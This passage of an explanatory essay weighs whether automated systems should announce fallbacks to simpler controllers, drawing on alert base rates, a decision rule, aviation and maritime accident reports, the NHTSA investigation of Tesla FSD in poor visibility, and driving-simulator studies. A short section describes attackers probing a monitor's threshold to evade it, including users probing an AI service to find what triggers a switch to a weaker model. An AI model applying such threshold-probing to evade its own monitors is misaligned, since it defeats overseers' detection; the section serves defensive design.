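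An unannounced fallback can also lead people to intervene badly. Auto GCAS has to notify the pilot when an automatic recovery starts and when it ends. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* lists this requirement under "do not interfere", next to the pilot's right to turn the system off. A pilot who felt the aircraft roll and pull up without explanation might well fight the maneuver. This reason for an announcement does not apply to a car whose driver cannot feel the fallback.

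### How many alerts would be false

Designers usually prefer a false alarm to a missed failure, so they set alarm thresholds low. According to *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation*, this is why most alarms in safety-related workplaces are false. Real failures are also rare, which raises the share of false alarms even when the monitor is good.

Suppose real degradation occurs on 1 trip in 1,000, the monitor detects it 95% of the time, and false alarms occur on 1% of the other trips. The table shows the expected results over 100,000 trips, both at that false alarm rate and at 0.1%.

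| | False alarms on 1% of trips | False alarms on 0.1% of trips |
|---|---|---|
| Trips with real degradation | 100 | 100 |
| Real degradations detected | 95 | 95 |
| False alarms | 999 | about 100 |
| Total alerts | 1,094 | about 195 |
| Share of alerts that reflect real degradation | about 9% | about 49% |

A driver who makes two trips a day would get about eight alerts a year from the first monitor, seven of them false. The second monitor would produce one or two a year, about half of them false. Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* applies the same arithmetic to software that detects attacks on computers and concludes that the false-alarm rate limits what such software can achieve.

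If the driver cannot check alerts, even a perfectly rational response wastes many of them. Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014), in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, explain that a rational person would respond to every alarm if the share of true alarms were above a cut-off, and to none if it were below. The cut-off depends on how harmful each kind of mistake is. If it were 20%, the driver with the first monitor would ignore all 1,094 alerts, including the 95 real ones. Real operators are less consistent, and simulator studies give conflicting results on how much false alarms reduce their response. Being able to check an alert helps, as in the glare example, where the driver can look up and see the sun.

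This arithmetic applies to messages that report a failure. "Camera unreliable" would be wrong in 91% of the first monitor's alerts, but "Basic steering is active, and it cannot avoid obstacles" would be right every time. The monitor hands over the task after every alert, including the false ones, so even after a false alert a driver who expects the car to avoid debris is mistaken. A designer can therefore remove most of the false statements by reporting the switch and leaving out the diagnosis.

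A driver who sees the message eight times and never meets any debris may still learn to ignore it. An unnecessary manoeuvre is also a nuisance, and an accurate announcement would not make up for it. During the development of Auto GCAS, one pilot said that a single false "fly-up", in which the aircraft pulled up for no reason, would probably lead pilots to turn the system off.

### Acting on alerts and relying on their absence

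Meyer's *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings* distinguishes two responses to a warning system. Compliance is acting when the system gives an alert. Reliance is assuming that all is well when there is no alert, and turning to something else. For example, a driver complies by gripping the wheel after a chime, and relies on the system by reading a message because no chime has sounded.

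Once a car has alerts, their absence carries information. Douer and Meyer state this as an inequality:

P(fault | alert) ≥ P(fault) ≥ P(fault | no alert)

With the first monitor in the table, an alert raises the chance of real degradation from 0.1% to about 9%. The absence of an alert lowers it to about 0.005%, because only 5 of the 98,906 trips without an alert involve degradation. This gives the driver a good reason to relax when there is no alert. If the monitor caught only half of the degradations, the absence of an alert would only roughly halve the driver's estimate of the danger. Reducing false alarms hardly changes the chance of degradation when there is no alert, so an engineer who improves the alerts in this way does not necessarily give drivers more reason to trust their absence.

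All this assumes that the car announces what the monitor detects. If the car never announces fallbacks, the dashboard looks the same whichever controller is steering, and the driver can infer nothing from it. But if the car announces only some fallbacks, a driver who has learned to relax when the dashboard shows no alert will also relax during the unannounced ones, so partial disclosure can leave the driver worse prepared for a silent fallback than no disclosure.

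Meyer's distinction also suggests that false alarms reduce compliance, while missed alerts reduce reliance. Manzey and colleagues cite experiments that support this separation and others in which false alarms reduced both. A silent fallback is much like a missed alert to a driver who learns of it afterwards, and may also reduce reliance. This would not always be bad, since less reliance means watching the road more.

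### A rule for deciding

One inequality can combine these arguments. It is an illustration and not an established standard: announce the fallback at once if

qG − rL − c > 0

- q is the chance that the informed operator prevents a loss that would otherwise occur, and G is the size of that loss.
- r is the chance that the operator's intervention causes a loss, and L is its size.
- c is the cost of the alert in attention, including any weakening of later alerts.

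Suppose a crash counts as a loss of 100 units whoever causes it, so that G = L = 100, and let r = 0.005 and c = 0.5. If q = 0.02, the result is 2 − 0.5 − 0.5 = +1, so the system should announce. If q = 0.002, the result is 0.2 − 0.5 − 0.5 = −0.8, so it should not. The break-even point is q = 0.01.

The premises for disclosure all bear on q, which is the product of three probabilities: that something happens during the fallback that the baseline controller cannot handle, that an uninformed driver would fail to deal with it, and that an informed driver would succeed. Near roadworks these might be 10%, 50% and 40%, which gives 0.02. On an empty motorway the first might be only 1%, which gives 0.002. The same car's switch to the baseline controller can therefore be worth announcing near roadworks but not on an empty motorway.

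The form of the announcement also matters. Suppose only a quarter as many drivers notice a silent icon as notice a chime, but the icon startles hardly anyone and takes little attention.

| | q | r | c | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chime near roadworks | 0.02 | 0.005 | 0.5 | +1.0 |
| Icon near roadworks | 0.005 | 0.0002 | 0.02 | +0.46 |
| Chime on an empty motorway | 0.002 | 0.005 | 0.5 | −0.8 |
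| Icon on an empty motorway | 0.0005 | 0.0002 | 0.02 | +0.01 |

On these invented numbers the chime is better near roadworks, while on the empty motorway the icon is just worth showing.

Simpler rules leave out the operator's mistakes. *Optimal Alarms for Vehicular Collision Detection* (2017) weighs the harm of a collision without warning against the harm of a false alarm. If the collision is ten times worse, an alarm is worthwhile once the chance of a collision exceeds 1 in 11. This calculation treats a correct alarm as harmless, as if the driver would always avoid the collision, and it has no term for a driver who swerves into another lane.

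The rule in *Attention-Sensitive Alerting* (Horvitz, Jacobs and Hovel, 2013), devised at Microsoft Research for email notifications, resembles the inequality more closely. The system sends an alert if its expected value exceeds the expected harm of interrupting the user. Most people check their email sooner or later, so the alert is worth only the loss it avoids by delivering the news earlier. A chime therefore adds little to an icon if the driver is about to glance at the dashboard.

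Horvitz and colleagues also consider waiting for a better moment, and combining several messages into one alert so that the user is interrupted only once. A car that switches controllers under each of six bridges could report all six switches in one message. Some events can be logged for later review. *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (2026) describes a data-centre control system that moves a portable computing job to another site when it can no longer meet all the constraints, and logs the relaxed constraint for the operator to review later. If the job cannot move and a constraint is violated, the system alerts the operator.

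The inequality treats each fallback separately, so it leaves out an effect that the motorway example doesn't show. If the car announces only the fallbacks worth announcing, drivers may take a quiet dashboard to mean that the neural network is steering. The designer could reduce the problem by explaining in advance that the car reports a fallback only when the driver needs to watch more closely. A quiet dashboard would then mean that no extra attention is needed, which the designer can try to make true. That still depends on the car estimating q correctly, and a car that has just lost its view of the road may estimate the likelihood of debris poorly.

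### When someone causes the fallback on purpose

An attacker may want the baseline controller in charge because it is slower or has a known weakness. Shining a bright light into the camera might trigger the switch. If the car visibly announces the fallback, the attacker learns that the attempt worked.

An attacker learns more from repeated attempts. Suppose the monitor triggers above a certain brightness. An attacker who can see whether each flash triggered it can halve the range of possible thresholds every time, and after ten flashes will know the threshold to within about a thousandth of the original range. The attacker could then blind the camera just enough to mislead the neural network without triggering the monitor, so the system would fail undetected instead of falling back.

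A silent fallback keeps this feedback from the attacker, but it also hides the attack from the people who could respond. A driver who doesn't know about the fallback has no reason to leave the area or report the light. Unless someone collects reports, nobody will notice if six cars switch controllers at the same junction in one afternoon. But if the system announces fallbacks, an attacker can trigger so many needless alerts that operators stop responding or turn the system off. Attacks are also probably much rarer than glare, so an alert that attributed the fallback to an attack would nearly always be wrong, for the reason Axelsson gives.

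The obvious compromise is to inform the operator without informing the attacker. A dashboard light does this if the attacker is outside the car, such as on a bridge, and the fallback does not change how the car moves. An encrypted message to a remote supervisor may do it too. The message has to reach someone with a duty to act on it. *Assured Autonomy* (Dai, Simchi-Levi and colleagues, 2026) would let designers give an AI system more autonomy only if each safety property had a measurable signal, an action fixed in advance and a clearly assigned person to escalate to, which would rule out relying on a log that nobody is responsible for reading.

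Private announcement is impossible in three situations. One is when the attacker controls the channel. *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots* (Sabouri, 2026) surveys attacks on remotely operated four-legged robots. It describes how an attacker on the wireless link can intercept, alter or block both the commands and the feedback to the operator. Such an attacker could read a fallback notice, suppress it, or forge one to provoke the operator into taking over. Sabouri rates protections for the communication link as mature enough for field use, but defences for the operator's side as largely experimental.

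The fallback may also be visible from outside. If the robot sits down or the car brakes, an attacker can see it without an announcement, so not telling the operator adds very little security.

The hardest situation is when the attacker is the operator. Someone using an online AI service can send many variations of a request to find out which ones cause a switch to a less capable model. Any notice to the user also reaches the attacker, and the provider cannot reliably tell that person from an honest user who needs to know which model produced the answer. The provider can still alert its own security staff. A vague or delayed notice would slow the search, but it would also leave honest users without that information while they decide whether to trust the answer.

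## What accident and defect investigators found

A designer applying the rule qG − rL − c > 0 has to know how often informed operators prevent a loss and how often they cause one. Accident investigators can show how each outcome happens but not how often. They use recordings and interviews with survivors to establish what the machine did, what the instruments displayed and what the people in charge believed.

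Accident investigations cannot show how often announced or unannounced fallbacks lead to crashes, because they start with an accident and miss the fallbacks that nobody noticed and that ended safely. Suppose one make of car has 9 million unannounced fallbacks and 1 million announced ones in a year, and that 9 crashes follow the unannounced ones and 3 follow the announced ones. Three quarters of the crash files would involve an unannounced fallback, yet a crash would be three times as likely after an announced one. Even that higher rate would be weak evidence that announcements cause crashes if the car announced only its most serious fallbacks.

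Three older accidents show how a change in automation can affect the people in charge. All three involved conventional automation with no learned components, and the triggers were a loose cable, a hand on a control wheel and a set of inconsistent speed readings. The accidents therefore provide no evidence about how reliably a monitor can judge a neural network, but people may respond to an indication, or to the lack of one, in similar ways when the system is learned.

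### Two changes that the crews missed

The cruise ship Royal Majesty left Bermuda for Boston on 9 June 1995 with 1,509 people on board. Within about an hour, the cable to its GPS antenna had come loose and the GPS receiver had fallen back to dead reckoning, which estimates position from the ship's last known position, heading and speed. The next evening the ship ran aground on a shoal about 10 miles east of Nantucket, about 17 miles from where its officers thought it was. The grounding injured nobody but cost about $7 million in repairs and lost business. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) published its findings in *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997).

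Dead reckoning cannot fully account for wind and current, and the error grew by roughly half a mile an hour, reaching 17 miles after about 33 hours. For the first few minutes, the fallback was almost as good as GPS, and an officer who didn't know about it was in no danger. It became dangerous because it went on for so long and nobody corrected it. How long a baseline controller stays adequate can matter as much as how good it is at the moment of the switch.

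The receiver did indicate the fallback, but only weakly. It chirped for about a second, like a wristwatch alarm, and then displayed "DR" (dead reckoning) and "SOL" (solution) in small letters for the rest of the voyage. It could also have set off a separate, louder alarm, but the installers had not connected one.

The officers mostly watched other equipment, which gave no sign of trouble. The ship's autopilot took its position from the GPS receiver. The receiver marked each position as valid or invalid, but the autopilot's software did not check the marker. The autopilot did compare the GPS position with its own dead-reckoning estimate, and would have sounded an alarm if the two had diverged. But both were now calculated from the same compass and speed log, so they matched, and the display showed the ship on its planned track.

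The officers believed they had a GPS position throughout. They plotted it every hour but did not check it against the ship's other radio-navigation receiver, which would have revealed the error. When a buoy appeared on the radar about where the chief officer expected one, he mistook it for the buoy at the entrance to the Boston traffic lanes. The second officer never saw the next buoy on the route but told the captain he had. Shortly before the grounding, lookouts reported discoloured water ahead, but the second officer did not change course.

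The NTSB attributed the accident to the officers' overreliance on the automation, poor training by the cruise line, flaws in the design and installation of the bridge equipment, and the second officer's failure to act on signs that the ship was off course. Its recommendations covered training officers for automated bridges, confirming a position with more than one source, and standards for designing, installing and testing such bridges. A louder alarm would have cost little and might well have been enough, since the officers had more than a day to respond, but the NTSB also wanted crews to be able to find errors that trigger no alarm.

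On 23 March 1994, the captain of Aeroflot flight 593, an Airbus A310 flying from Moscow to Hong Kong, let his two children take turns in his seat. His 15-year-old son turned the control wheel while the autopilot was flying and kept up the pressure for about half a minute. This disconnected the autopilot from the ailerons, the wing surfaces that bank the aircraft. The autopilot still controlled pitch, the angle of the nose, but nothing was controlling the bank. The aircraft rolled slowly to the right and eventually went out of control. All 75 people on board died.

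The Russian accident commission found that the A310 had no warning at all for this kind of partial disconnection, although popular accounts often mention an indicator light that the pilots overlooked. The commission added that the pilots may not have known the disconnection was possible, because the flight manual and their training did not properly cover it.

The boy noticed first and asked why the aircraft was turning. The pilots thought it might be entering a holding pattern, a circuit that aircraft fly while they wait. While they tried to work out why, the bank grew past the aircraft's operating limit. The autopilot was still holding altitude, so it raised the nose until the wings began to lose lift. About two and a half minutes passed between the boy's question and the impact, but the pilots could have levelled the wings easily for only a fraction of that time.

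The commission listed the captain's decision to give up his seat first among the causes. The aircraft had neither the disconnection signal that Russian airworthiness standards called for nor a strong warning of excessive bank, and the commission concluded that either could have alerted the crew in time. It also found that the manual and training should have given fuller information.

A complete disconnection of the autopilot would have set off an alarm. In this accident, the part of the autopilot that still worked helped to hide the loss of the other part, because the aircraft held its altitude and its turn seemed intentional. A car that hands only its steering to a simpler controller, while the learned component still controls speed, could mislead its driver in the same way.

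### A change that the crew heard

On Air France flight 447, the aircraft, an Airbus A330, announced a change of control law, and the crew still lost control. When a pilot moves the sidestick, computers work out how to move the control surfaces, and Airbus calls the rules they apply a control law.

In normal law, pulling or pushing the sidestick sets how sharply the aircraft curves up or down. If the pilot releases it with the wings level, the aircraft holds its path. The computers also enforce limits, called protections, on bank, pitch, speed, load on the airframe and angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air. If that angle becomes too large, the wing stalls, losing much of its lift. In normal law, the computers keep the aircraft out of a stall even if the pilot holds the sidestick fully back.

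The computers need reliable sensor data to do this. If they lose enough of it, they fall back to alternate law, which has fewer protections and exists in several versions. The version on flight 447 kept the load limit but lost the protections against stalling and steep banking. It also made the aircraft roll more sharply when the pilot moved the sidestick sideways. Pitch control worked much as before, so a pilot who pulled back would notice little difference, although the aircraft could now stall.

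The A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris on the night of 1 June 2009, with 228 people on board. At 35,000 feet over the Atlantic, ice crystals blocked the probes that measure airspeed. The readings became inconsistent, the autopilot disconnected, and the flight controls reverted to alternate law. France's accident investigation bureau, the BEA, used the flight recorders to reconstruct the rest of the flight in its 2012 final report.

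An alarm sounded, and the central display showed that the autopilot was off and that the aircraft was in alternate law with protections lost. Within about 20 seconds, the pilot not flying had remarked that they had lost their speed readings and had read out the alternate-law message, but the pilot flying had already pulled the nose up. The aircraft climbed to about 38,000 feet and lost speed. About 46 seconds after the autopilot disconnected, a continuous stall warning began and lasted 54 seconds. None of the pilots mentioned a stall. The BEA concluded that they never understood that the aircraft was stalling and so never tried to recover. The airspeed readings were wrong for less than a minute, but the aircraft remained in alternate law until it hit the sea, 4 minutes and 23 seconds after the autopilot disconnected.

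The pilots received messages about the consequences of the fault but not its cause. The computers had detected that the airspeeds disagreed, but there was no plain message to that effect, and the BEA listed that omission among the factors in the accident. "Alternate law" was accurate but didn't help the pilots decide what to do with the sidestick. This is an argument against announcing only the switch without the diagnosis, even though leaving out the diagnosis is otherwise a good way to avoid false statements.

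The BEA also considered that the pilot flying may have shared a common belief that the aircraft could not stall. This belief is correct in normal law, and a pilot could fly for years without seeing it proved wrong. The stall warning also stopped when the measured speed fell so low that the computers rejected the data. It came back when the pilot lowered the nose, so the correct action seemed to trigger the warning.

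The BEA recommended that pilots regularly practise flying by hand and recovering from stalls, including at high altitude. It also asked regulators to consider requiring an angle-of-attack display and to review the stall warning and the guidance bars on the pilots' displays. The bars had at times pointed towards raising the nose.

Flight 447 suggests that an announcement has little value when the operator has had almost no practice at the task and has less than a minute to understand it. The pilot's intervention made things worse. Holding the nose and engine power roughly steady would probably have kept the aircraft flying until the airspeed readings returned. The accident is weaker evidence for silent fallback, because the autopilot had stopped flying and alternate law needs a pilot, so no baseline controller could have continued alone.

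### Tesla's cameras in glare, fog and dust

The main modern case, the US investigation of Tesla's FSD in poor visibility, involves learned perception. Tesla began moving from cameras and radar to cameras alone in mid-2021. According to NHTSA, Tesla then developed a "degradation detection system", which monitors for conditions that make the cameras unreliable, and sent it to new and existing cars as a software update.

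On 28 November 2023, a Tesla with FSD engaged struck and killed a pedestrian in poor visibility. Tesla submitted its crash report to NHTSA on 27 June 2024 and began developing an update to the monitor the next day. NHTSA records this sequence but does not claim that the crash prompted the update.

NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation, PE24031, in October 2024 and upgraded it to an engineering analysis, EA26002, on 18 March 2026. The case grew and its subject changed between those dates. The table combines the opening documents with the definitions in NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE24031-01* (2024) and its letter of July 2026.

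| | Preliminary evaluation | Engineering analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated number of vehicles | 2,410,002 | 3,203,754 |
| Crashes under investigation | 4 at the start | 9, plus 6 possibly related incidents |
| Alleged defect | FSD does not fully detect poor visibility or respond to it appropriately | The monitor does not detect that FSD is degraded and warn the driver appropriately |
| A crash counts if FSD was engaged at any time from | 30 seconds before it began | 15 seconds before it began |

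The original wording covered the driving itself, so it would have included a car that recognised fog but failed to slow down. The later wording covers the monitor and the alert, so the agency is now investigating something very close to fallback disclosure, in a fleet of about 3.2 million vehicles.

But FSD's backup is the driver, so the case can show only what happens when a supervisor learns late, or never learns, that the system has degraded. It is not evidence about whether a car should announce a switch to a simpler controller that can handle the situation.

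One of the nine crashes killed a person and another injured a person. Tesla's answers to NHTSA revealed more crashes with the same missed detections or late alerts. In each of these, FSD had also lost track of a vehicle ahead or had never detected it. An attentive driver might have seen that vehicle, depending on how much the glare or fog also affected human vision.

In its 2024 letter, NHTSA suggested that drivers may not have known they were responsible for deciding where and when FSD was fit to be used. If so, an alert about poor visibility would have had to both report the condition and remind the driver that they were responsible for dealing with it.

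### Detecting too late and warning too late

A driver who hears a late alert cannot tell which part of the system was slow. Suppose glare blinds a car's cameras when it is 5 seconds away from a stationary vehicle. In one car, the monitor takes 3 seconds to detect the problem and the alert sounds at once. In another, the monitor takes half a second, but the software waits a further 2.5 seconds before alerting the driver, perhaps to avoid a false alarm. Both drivers have 2 seconds left to react, but fixing the first car requires a faster monitor, while fixing the second requires a shorter wait before the alert.

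Neither driver has enough time. In the earlier braking example, the car is moving at 20 m/s and its brakes slow it at 5 m/s². If the driver needs 1.5 seconds to react, the car travels 30 m before the brakes act and another 40 m while it stops, so the alert has to come at least 3.5 seconds before the car would reach the obstacle. With 2 seconds' notice, the driver brakes for only the last 10 m, and the car hits the obstacle at about 17 m/s (62 km/h). With one second's notice, it hits at full speed.

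NHTSA links these faults with "and/or" and gives no separate counts, so nobody outside Tesla and the agency can yet say how many of the nine crashes involved each one. The agency also has not published how many seconds "immediately before" means, although the drivers' chances of avoiding a crash depended on that time.

The only figure on whether a remedy would have helped comes from Tesla, whose analysis after the crashes indicated that the updated monitor might have affected 3 of the 9 if the cars had had it. That does not mean it would have prevented them, and NHTSA does not report whether the update would have helped by detecting the problem sooner or by alerting the driver sooner. By the same analysis, the update would not have changed the other six crashes. The agency's stated concern accordingly covers the monitor both as Tesla first released it and after the update.

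The remaining six may still have been detectable. Tesla's update was only one possible change, and a different monitor, an additional sensor or an earlier alert might have made a difference.

NHTSA's letter to Tesla of 2 July 2026 contains 24 requests, several of which would distinguish silent degradation from undetected failures. The agency asks Tesla to list the poor-visibility conditions in which FSD detects a problem and stays engaged, those in which it detects a problem and hands over to the driver, and those it cannot detect. Silent degradation, if it exists, belongs in the first list, and undetected failures belong in the third.

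For each crash, the agency also wants the time between the last visibility alert and the impact, and a recreation of what the car's screen would have shown just before the crash. It could use these to establish what the driver had a chance to notice, much as the NTSB did with the small letters on the Royal Majesty's receiver.

Some of NHTSA's requests concern Tesla's decision to remove radar. Tesla had given the agency an internal document titled "Radar Saves Us", and NHTSA now wants the test records and internal messages behind it because it considers the document relevant to what Tesla understood about the limits of cameras. Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla’s ‘Radar Saves Us’ document in FSD crash probe* says the document almost certainly shows radar catching hazards that cameras miss. Electrek, which is openly critical of Tesla, is guessing from the title and admits that it does not know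 what the document contains.

In its 24 requests, the agency did not ask directly how often FSD drove through glare or fog without a crash. Tesla is to supply monthly mileage for each driving mode, which the agency could use to calculate crashes per mile. To find out how often a silent degradation leads to a crash, the agency would also need the total number of degraded episodes, including those without a crash. It requested counts of the monitor's correct and mistaken triggers, which may provide part of this information, but those counts come from Tesla's datasets, where the mix of conditions can differ from the mix on the road.

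### The yellow alert and the missing chime

In its fourteenth request, NHTSA asks about the 2024 update that turned the "FSD Degraded" alert yellow and silenced it. Tesla's reasons for the change are not public, but it may have wanted to spare drivers needless interruptions. If the chime often sounded when FSD was driving adequately, drivers would have learned to ignore it. A separate request lends this explanation some plausibility. In it, NHTSA asks about every change since April 2023 that was meant to reduce false detections of poor visibility and the needless braking they caused, and whether those changes also led the system to miss correct detections. The agency evidently suspects a trade-off between reducing nuisance and maintaining safety.

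Removing the sound mainly disadvantages inattentive drivers. Someone watching the road can usually see fog or low sun and has only a modest need for an alert. Someone looking at a phone would hear a chime but miss a yellow message on the car's screen. Without the sound, the alert mainly reaches the drivers who need it least. In the decision rule, removing the sound lowers c, the attention the alert takes up, but it may lower q by more, since q depends on reaching drivers who would otherwise fail to act.

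The change is harder to connect to the crashes. The fatal crash happened in November 2023, before Tesla changed the alert, so the change cannot have contributed to it. For the others, NHTSA has asked for the software version in each car and the number of visual, audible and internal alerts, but has not published the answers. The change would also be irrelevant to any crash in which the monitor detected nothing.

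Drivers' expectations affect how they interpret a dashboard with no alert. The July letter contains 15 public statements by Tesla and its chief executive, Elon Musk, and NHTSA asks whether each one implies more capability than the system has. In one, Tesla wrote that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions". In another, Musk replied to a post about FSD's difficulties in fog, rain and direct sunlight by writing that it "can operate in all conditions". A driver who believes these statements has little reason to be more careful in fog while the screen looks normal, and may not take a yellow message very seriously. The agency also asks Tesla how well customers understand what FSD can do in poor visibility. Good data on this would be valuable, because investigators can otherwise only infer a driver's beliefs from what the driver did or said afterwards.

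### Tesla's position and the state of the case

Tesla's instructions make the driver responsible. A footnote on its website, which NHTSA cites, states that FSD requires active supervision and does not make the car autonomous. Krisher reported in *US agency says Tesla's public statements imply that its vehicles can drive* that Tesla gave the same message in its manuals and its briefings to the agency, and that the agency had asked it in May 2024 to make its public messages consistent with them. Under this view, a late alert is regrettable but not decisive because the driver should already have been watching, but alerts exist for the moments when the driver has missed something.

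Tesla said in an April 2025 earnings call that a "direct photon-counting" capability eliminates the degradation that glare causes in its cameras. NHTSA did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it, and has since asked for the tests. As the agency reports it, the claim concerns glare, but some of the crashes happened in fog or dust.

Musk has defended the removal of radar on safety grounds. In messages that Electrek published, he argued that ordinary radar adds more noise than useful information, so a car with cameras alone is safer than one with both. He granted that adding high-resolution radar to cameras would be better than using cameras alone, but said no such radar existed at the time. Electrek disputes this. His argument has some engineering merit, because the software has to decide which sensor to believe when two disagree. But he was discussing how well the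 car perceives the road in general, and did not address whether a second kind of sensor could also help the monitor by revealing that the cameras have missed a vehicle.

Most of Tesla's detailed answers are not public. In its *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2024), Tesla asked NHTSA to keep the marked parts of its first response secret in perpetuity, arguing that disclosure would help competitors and that "nefarious actors" could use the information to damage its brand. NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025) records that a later response has no public version because Tesla claimed confidentiality for all of it. Tesla's *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2026) makes a similar claim for marked data on eight incidents. Such requests are common and do not indicate a defect. But outsiders cannot check the analysis behind the figure of three crashes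 in nine or learn how the other six went undetected or unannounced.

Tesla had until 12 August 2026 to answer the July letter. According to NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026), the company asked for six more weeks on eight of the requests, and the agency extended their deadline to 23 September. The eight include the crash-by-crash data, the full list of driver alerts, the changes meant to reduce false detections and the material behind "Radar Saves Us". The question about the yellow alert is not one of them, so its answer was still due in August. Tesla may again ask for confidentiality. If it does, the public will learn the reasons for the change only if the agency describes them in its conclusions.

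The agency must complete an engineering analysis before it can seek a recall, as KSL's *US agency upgrades probe into 3.2 million Tesla vehicles over self-driving crashes* explains. The analysis can also end without a recall. Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026) described the investigation as still in progress in October 2026, and the defect remains alleged.

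## Driving experiments with and without a warning

Researchers can stage the same failure with and without an alert to learn what difference the alert makes, which they can't learn from accident files. Usually, a volunteer sits in a driving simulator while the automation drives. At a moment the researchers choose, the automation stops steering or braking properly, and the volunteer has to notice and take over. The researchers measure how long that takes, how close the car comes to an obstacle or the lane edge, and whether it leaves the lane or crashes.

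Researchers call any failure without an alert a silent failure. Most have undetected failures in mind, but the results are also relevant to silent fallbacks, which look the same to a driver. A bigger obstacle to applying the results to fallbacks is that in most of these experiments no baseline controller takes over, so the driver is the only backup.

### The same failure with and without an alert

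Alambeigi and McDonald (2023) made the most direct comparison in *A Bayesian Regression Analysis of the Effects of Alert Presence*. In a simulator, they varied whether drivers received an alert, how critical the situation was, and which of two driving scenarios the failure occurred in. They measured the smallest time to collision (the seconds left before impact if nothing changes) and the strongest acceleration after the driver took over, which indicates how violent the manoeuvre was.

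Without an alert, drivers took over later, came closer to a collision and manoeuvred more violently. Alambeigi and McDonald considered the average delay small in practice, but the other two effects were large enough to matter for safety. The alert's effect depended on how critical the situation was, and they concluded that silent failures contribute to unsafe manoeuvres in the more critical situations. The alert mattered less than how critical the situation was. Safe-D, the research centre that funded the project, gives the same ranking in its summary.

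A small delay in braking can greatly reduce safety because a braking car is still moving quite fast a few metres before it stops. The car in the earlier braking example needs 40 m to stop from 20 m/s. A driver who starts braking 41 m from an obstacle stops one metre short of it. A driver who starts 0.3 s later, 35 m from the obstacle, hits it at about 7 m/s (25 km/h) or has to brake much harder to avoid it.

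A smaller comparison on public roads had a more reassuring result. In *Evaluation of simulated Level 2 hands-free driving in real traffic*, Witt, Raisch and colleagues at BMW tested 20 drivers on a highway in Phoenix, Arizona, and had usable video of 18. They modified a production car so that its lane-keeping system appeared to be hands-free, and a safety driver in the passenger seat could make the car drift towards the right shoulder. Each driver experienced one drift with an urgent takeover request and, later in the trip, one without warning.

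Drivers responded between 0.4 and 1.4 s after the car began to drift, and they were significantly faster with the warning (U = 70, p < 0.05). All of them steered back into the lane both times. Several let one wheel cross the lane marking, but there were no crashes or near misses.

The warned drift always came first, so the size of the benefit is uncertain. Drivers normally react faster with practice, so the warning may have helped more than the comparison suggests, but they may also have grown tired or complacent before the second drift. The safety driver triggered a drift only when the driver was attentive and traffic was light. This was a sensible precaution on a public road, but it excluded inattentive drivers, who would probably benefit most from a warning.

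Some drivers also reacted so strongly that the safety driver had to steady the car. Such overreactions would add to r, the decision rule's term for the chance that an intervention causes a loss.

In interviews after the drive, eight of the 18 drivers said they thought the system, not the driver, was responsible for the driving. Seven of those eight had never used such a system before. Even so, all eight grabbed the wheel quickly. That is encouraging, although a driver with the same belief might behave differently after months of trouble-free trips.

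### How drivers notice a failure without an alert

A driver who gets no alert may still see the car drift, feel it move or notice a change on the dashboard. Louw, Kuo and colleagues (2019) studied all three cues in *Engaging in NDRTs* (non-driving-related tasks) *affects drivers' responses and glance patterns*, with 30 drivers in a moving simulator at the University of Leeds. Each driver experienced 12 failures on a simulated motorway at 70 mph. At each failure the automation switched off and the steering angle shifted by 0.2 degrees, which the researchers had tuned to be hard to detect. No alert sounded, but a status icon on the dashboard stopped showing the automation as engaged, so drivers could notice the failure by looking at it.

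In one drive, the drivers only had to watch the road and read out words on roadside signs. In the other, they also had to find upward-pointing arrows on a touchscreen. They took over after all 360 failures, but in 50 of the 356 with usable data, they didn't do so in time to keep the centre of the car in the lane. This happened in about 20% of the failures in the touchscreen drives (35) and about 8% in the other drives (15).

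The paper reports an average takeover time of 2.18 s without the touchscreen and 1.49 s with it, but it also states that the touchscreen slowed drivers down, so the two figures are probably swapped. A fast reaction did not guarantee a safe outcome, since 32 of the 50 excursions happened on curves, where drivers responded faster than on straight roads (1.52 s against 2.41 s).

Eye tracking showed that drivers looked for an explanation in the display area, which included the steering wheel. Without the touchscreen task, they directed 19% of their fixations there in the 10 s before a failure and 33% in the 2 s after it, while the share on the road fell from 75% to 64%. Louw and colleagues concluded that the display needs a correct and easily understood message, in a place that does not draw the eyes away from the road for long. This is a reason to announce a failure even when the driver has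 already felt that something is wrong.

*How Do Drivers Respond to Silent Automation Failures?* (Bianchi Piccinini, Lehtonen and Forcolin, 2019) compared ordinary cruise control, which only holds a set speed, with adaptive cruise control, which also keeps a distance from the car in front. When the adaptive system failed without warning and the car in front braked, drivers braked later than they did with ordinary cruise control. With both systems, drivers braked sooner in more critical situations.

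The researchers tested two explanations based on looming, the growth of the leading car's image as the gap closes. A driver may be less alert while supervising automation and so respond to looming more weakly. Or the driver may expect the adaptive system to brake and so ignore looming that the system would normally handle. Both models fitted the braking times, but the expectation model needed no parameter values beyond those fitted to ordinary cruise control, which is a point in its favour. *Modeling Driver Behavior during Automated Vehicle Platooning Failures* (McDonald, Sarkar and colleagues, 2021) likewise found that models based on looming described drivers' responses better than traditional reaction-time models.

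Which explanation is right affects what kind of warning designers should choose. If drivers are slow to react because they expect the car to brake, a message that the car no longer keeps its distance would correct that expectation. If they are slow because they are drowsy or bored, any noise might work just as well.

### Why drivers notice gentle failures later

Reaction times are hard to compare when some failures leave far more time than others. Researchers on steering therefore often use time to lane crossing, the time until the car would cross the lane edge if nobody corrected it. A car that is 1.5 m from the edge and drifting sideways at 0.5 m/s has a time to lane crossing of 3 s. If a car in the middle of its lane stops turning on a bend and goes straight on, the time until its centre leaves the lane is approximately

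t = √(R × w) / v

where R is the radius of the bend, w the width of the lane and v the speed. With a standard British lane width of 3.65 m, this gives 1.6 s for a rural bend of 500 m radius at 60 mph and 2.7 s for a motorway bend of 2,000 m radius at 70 mph.

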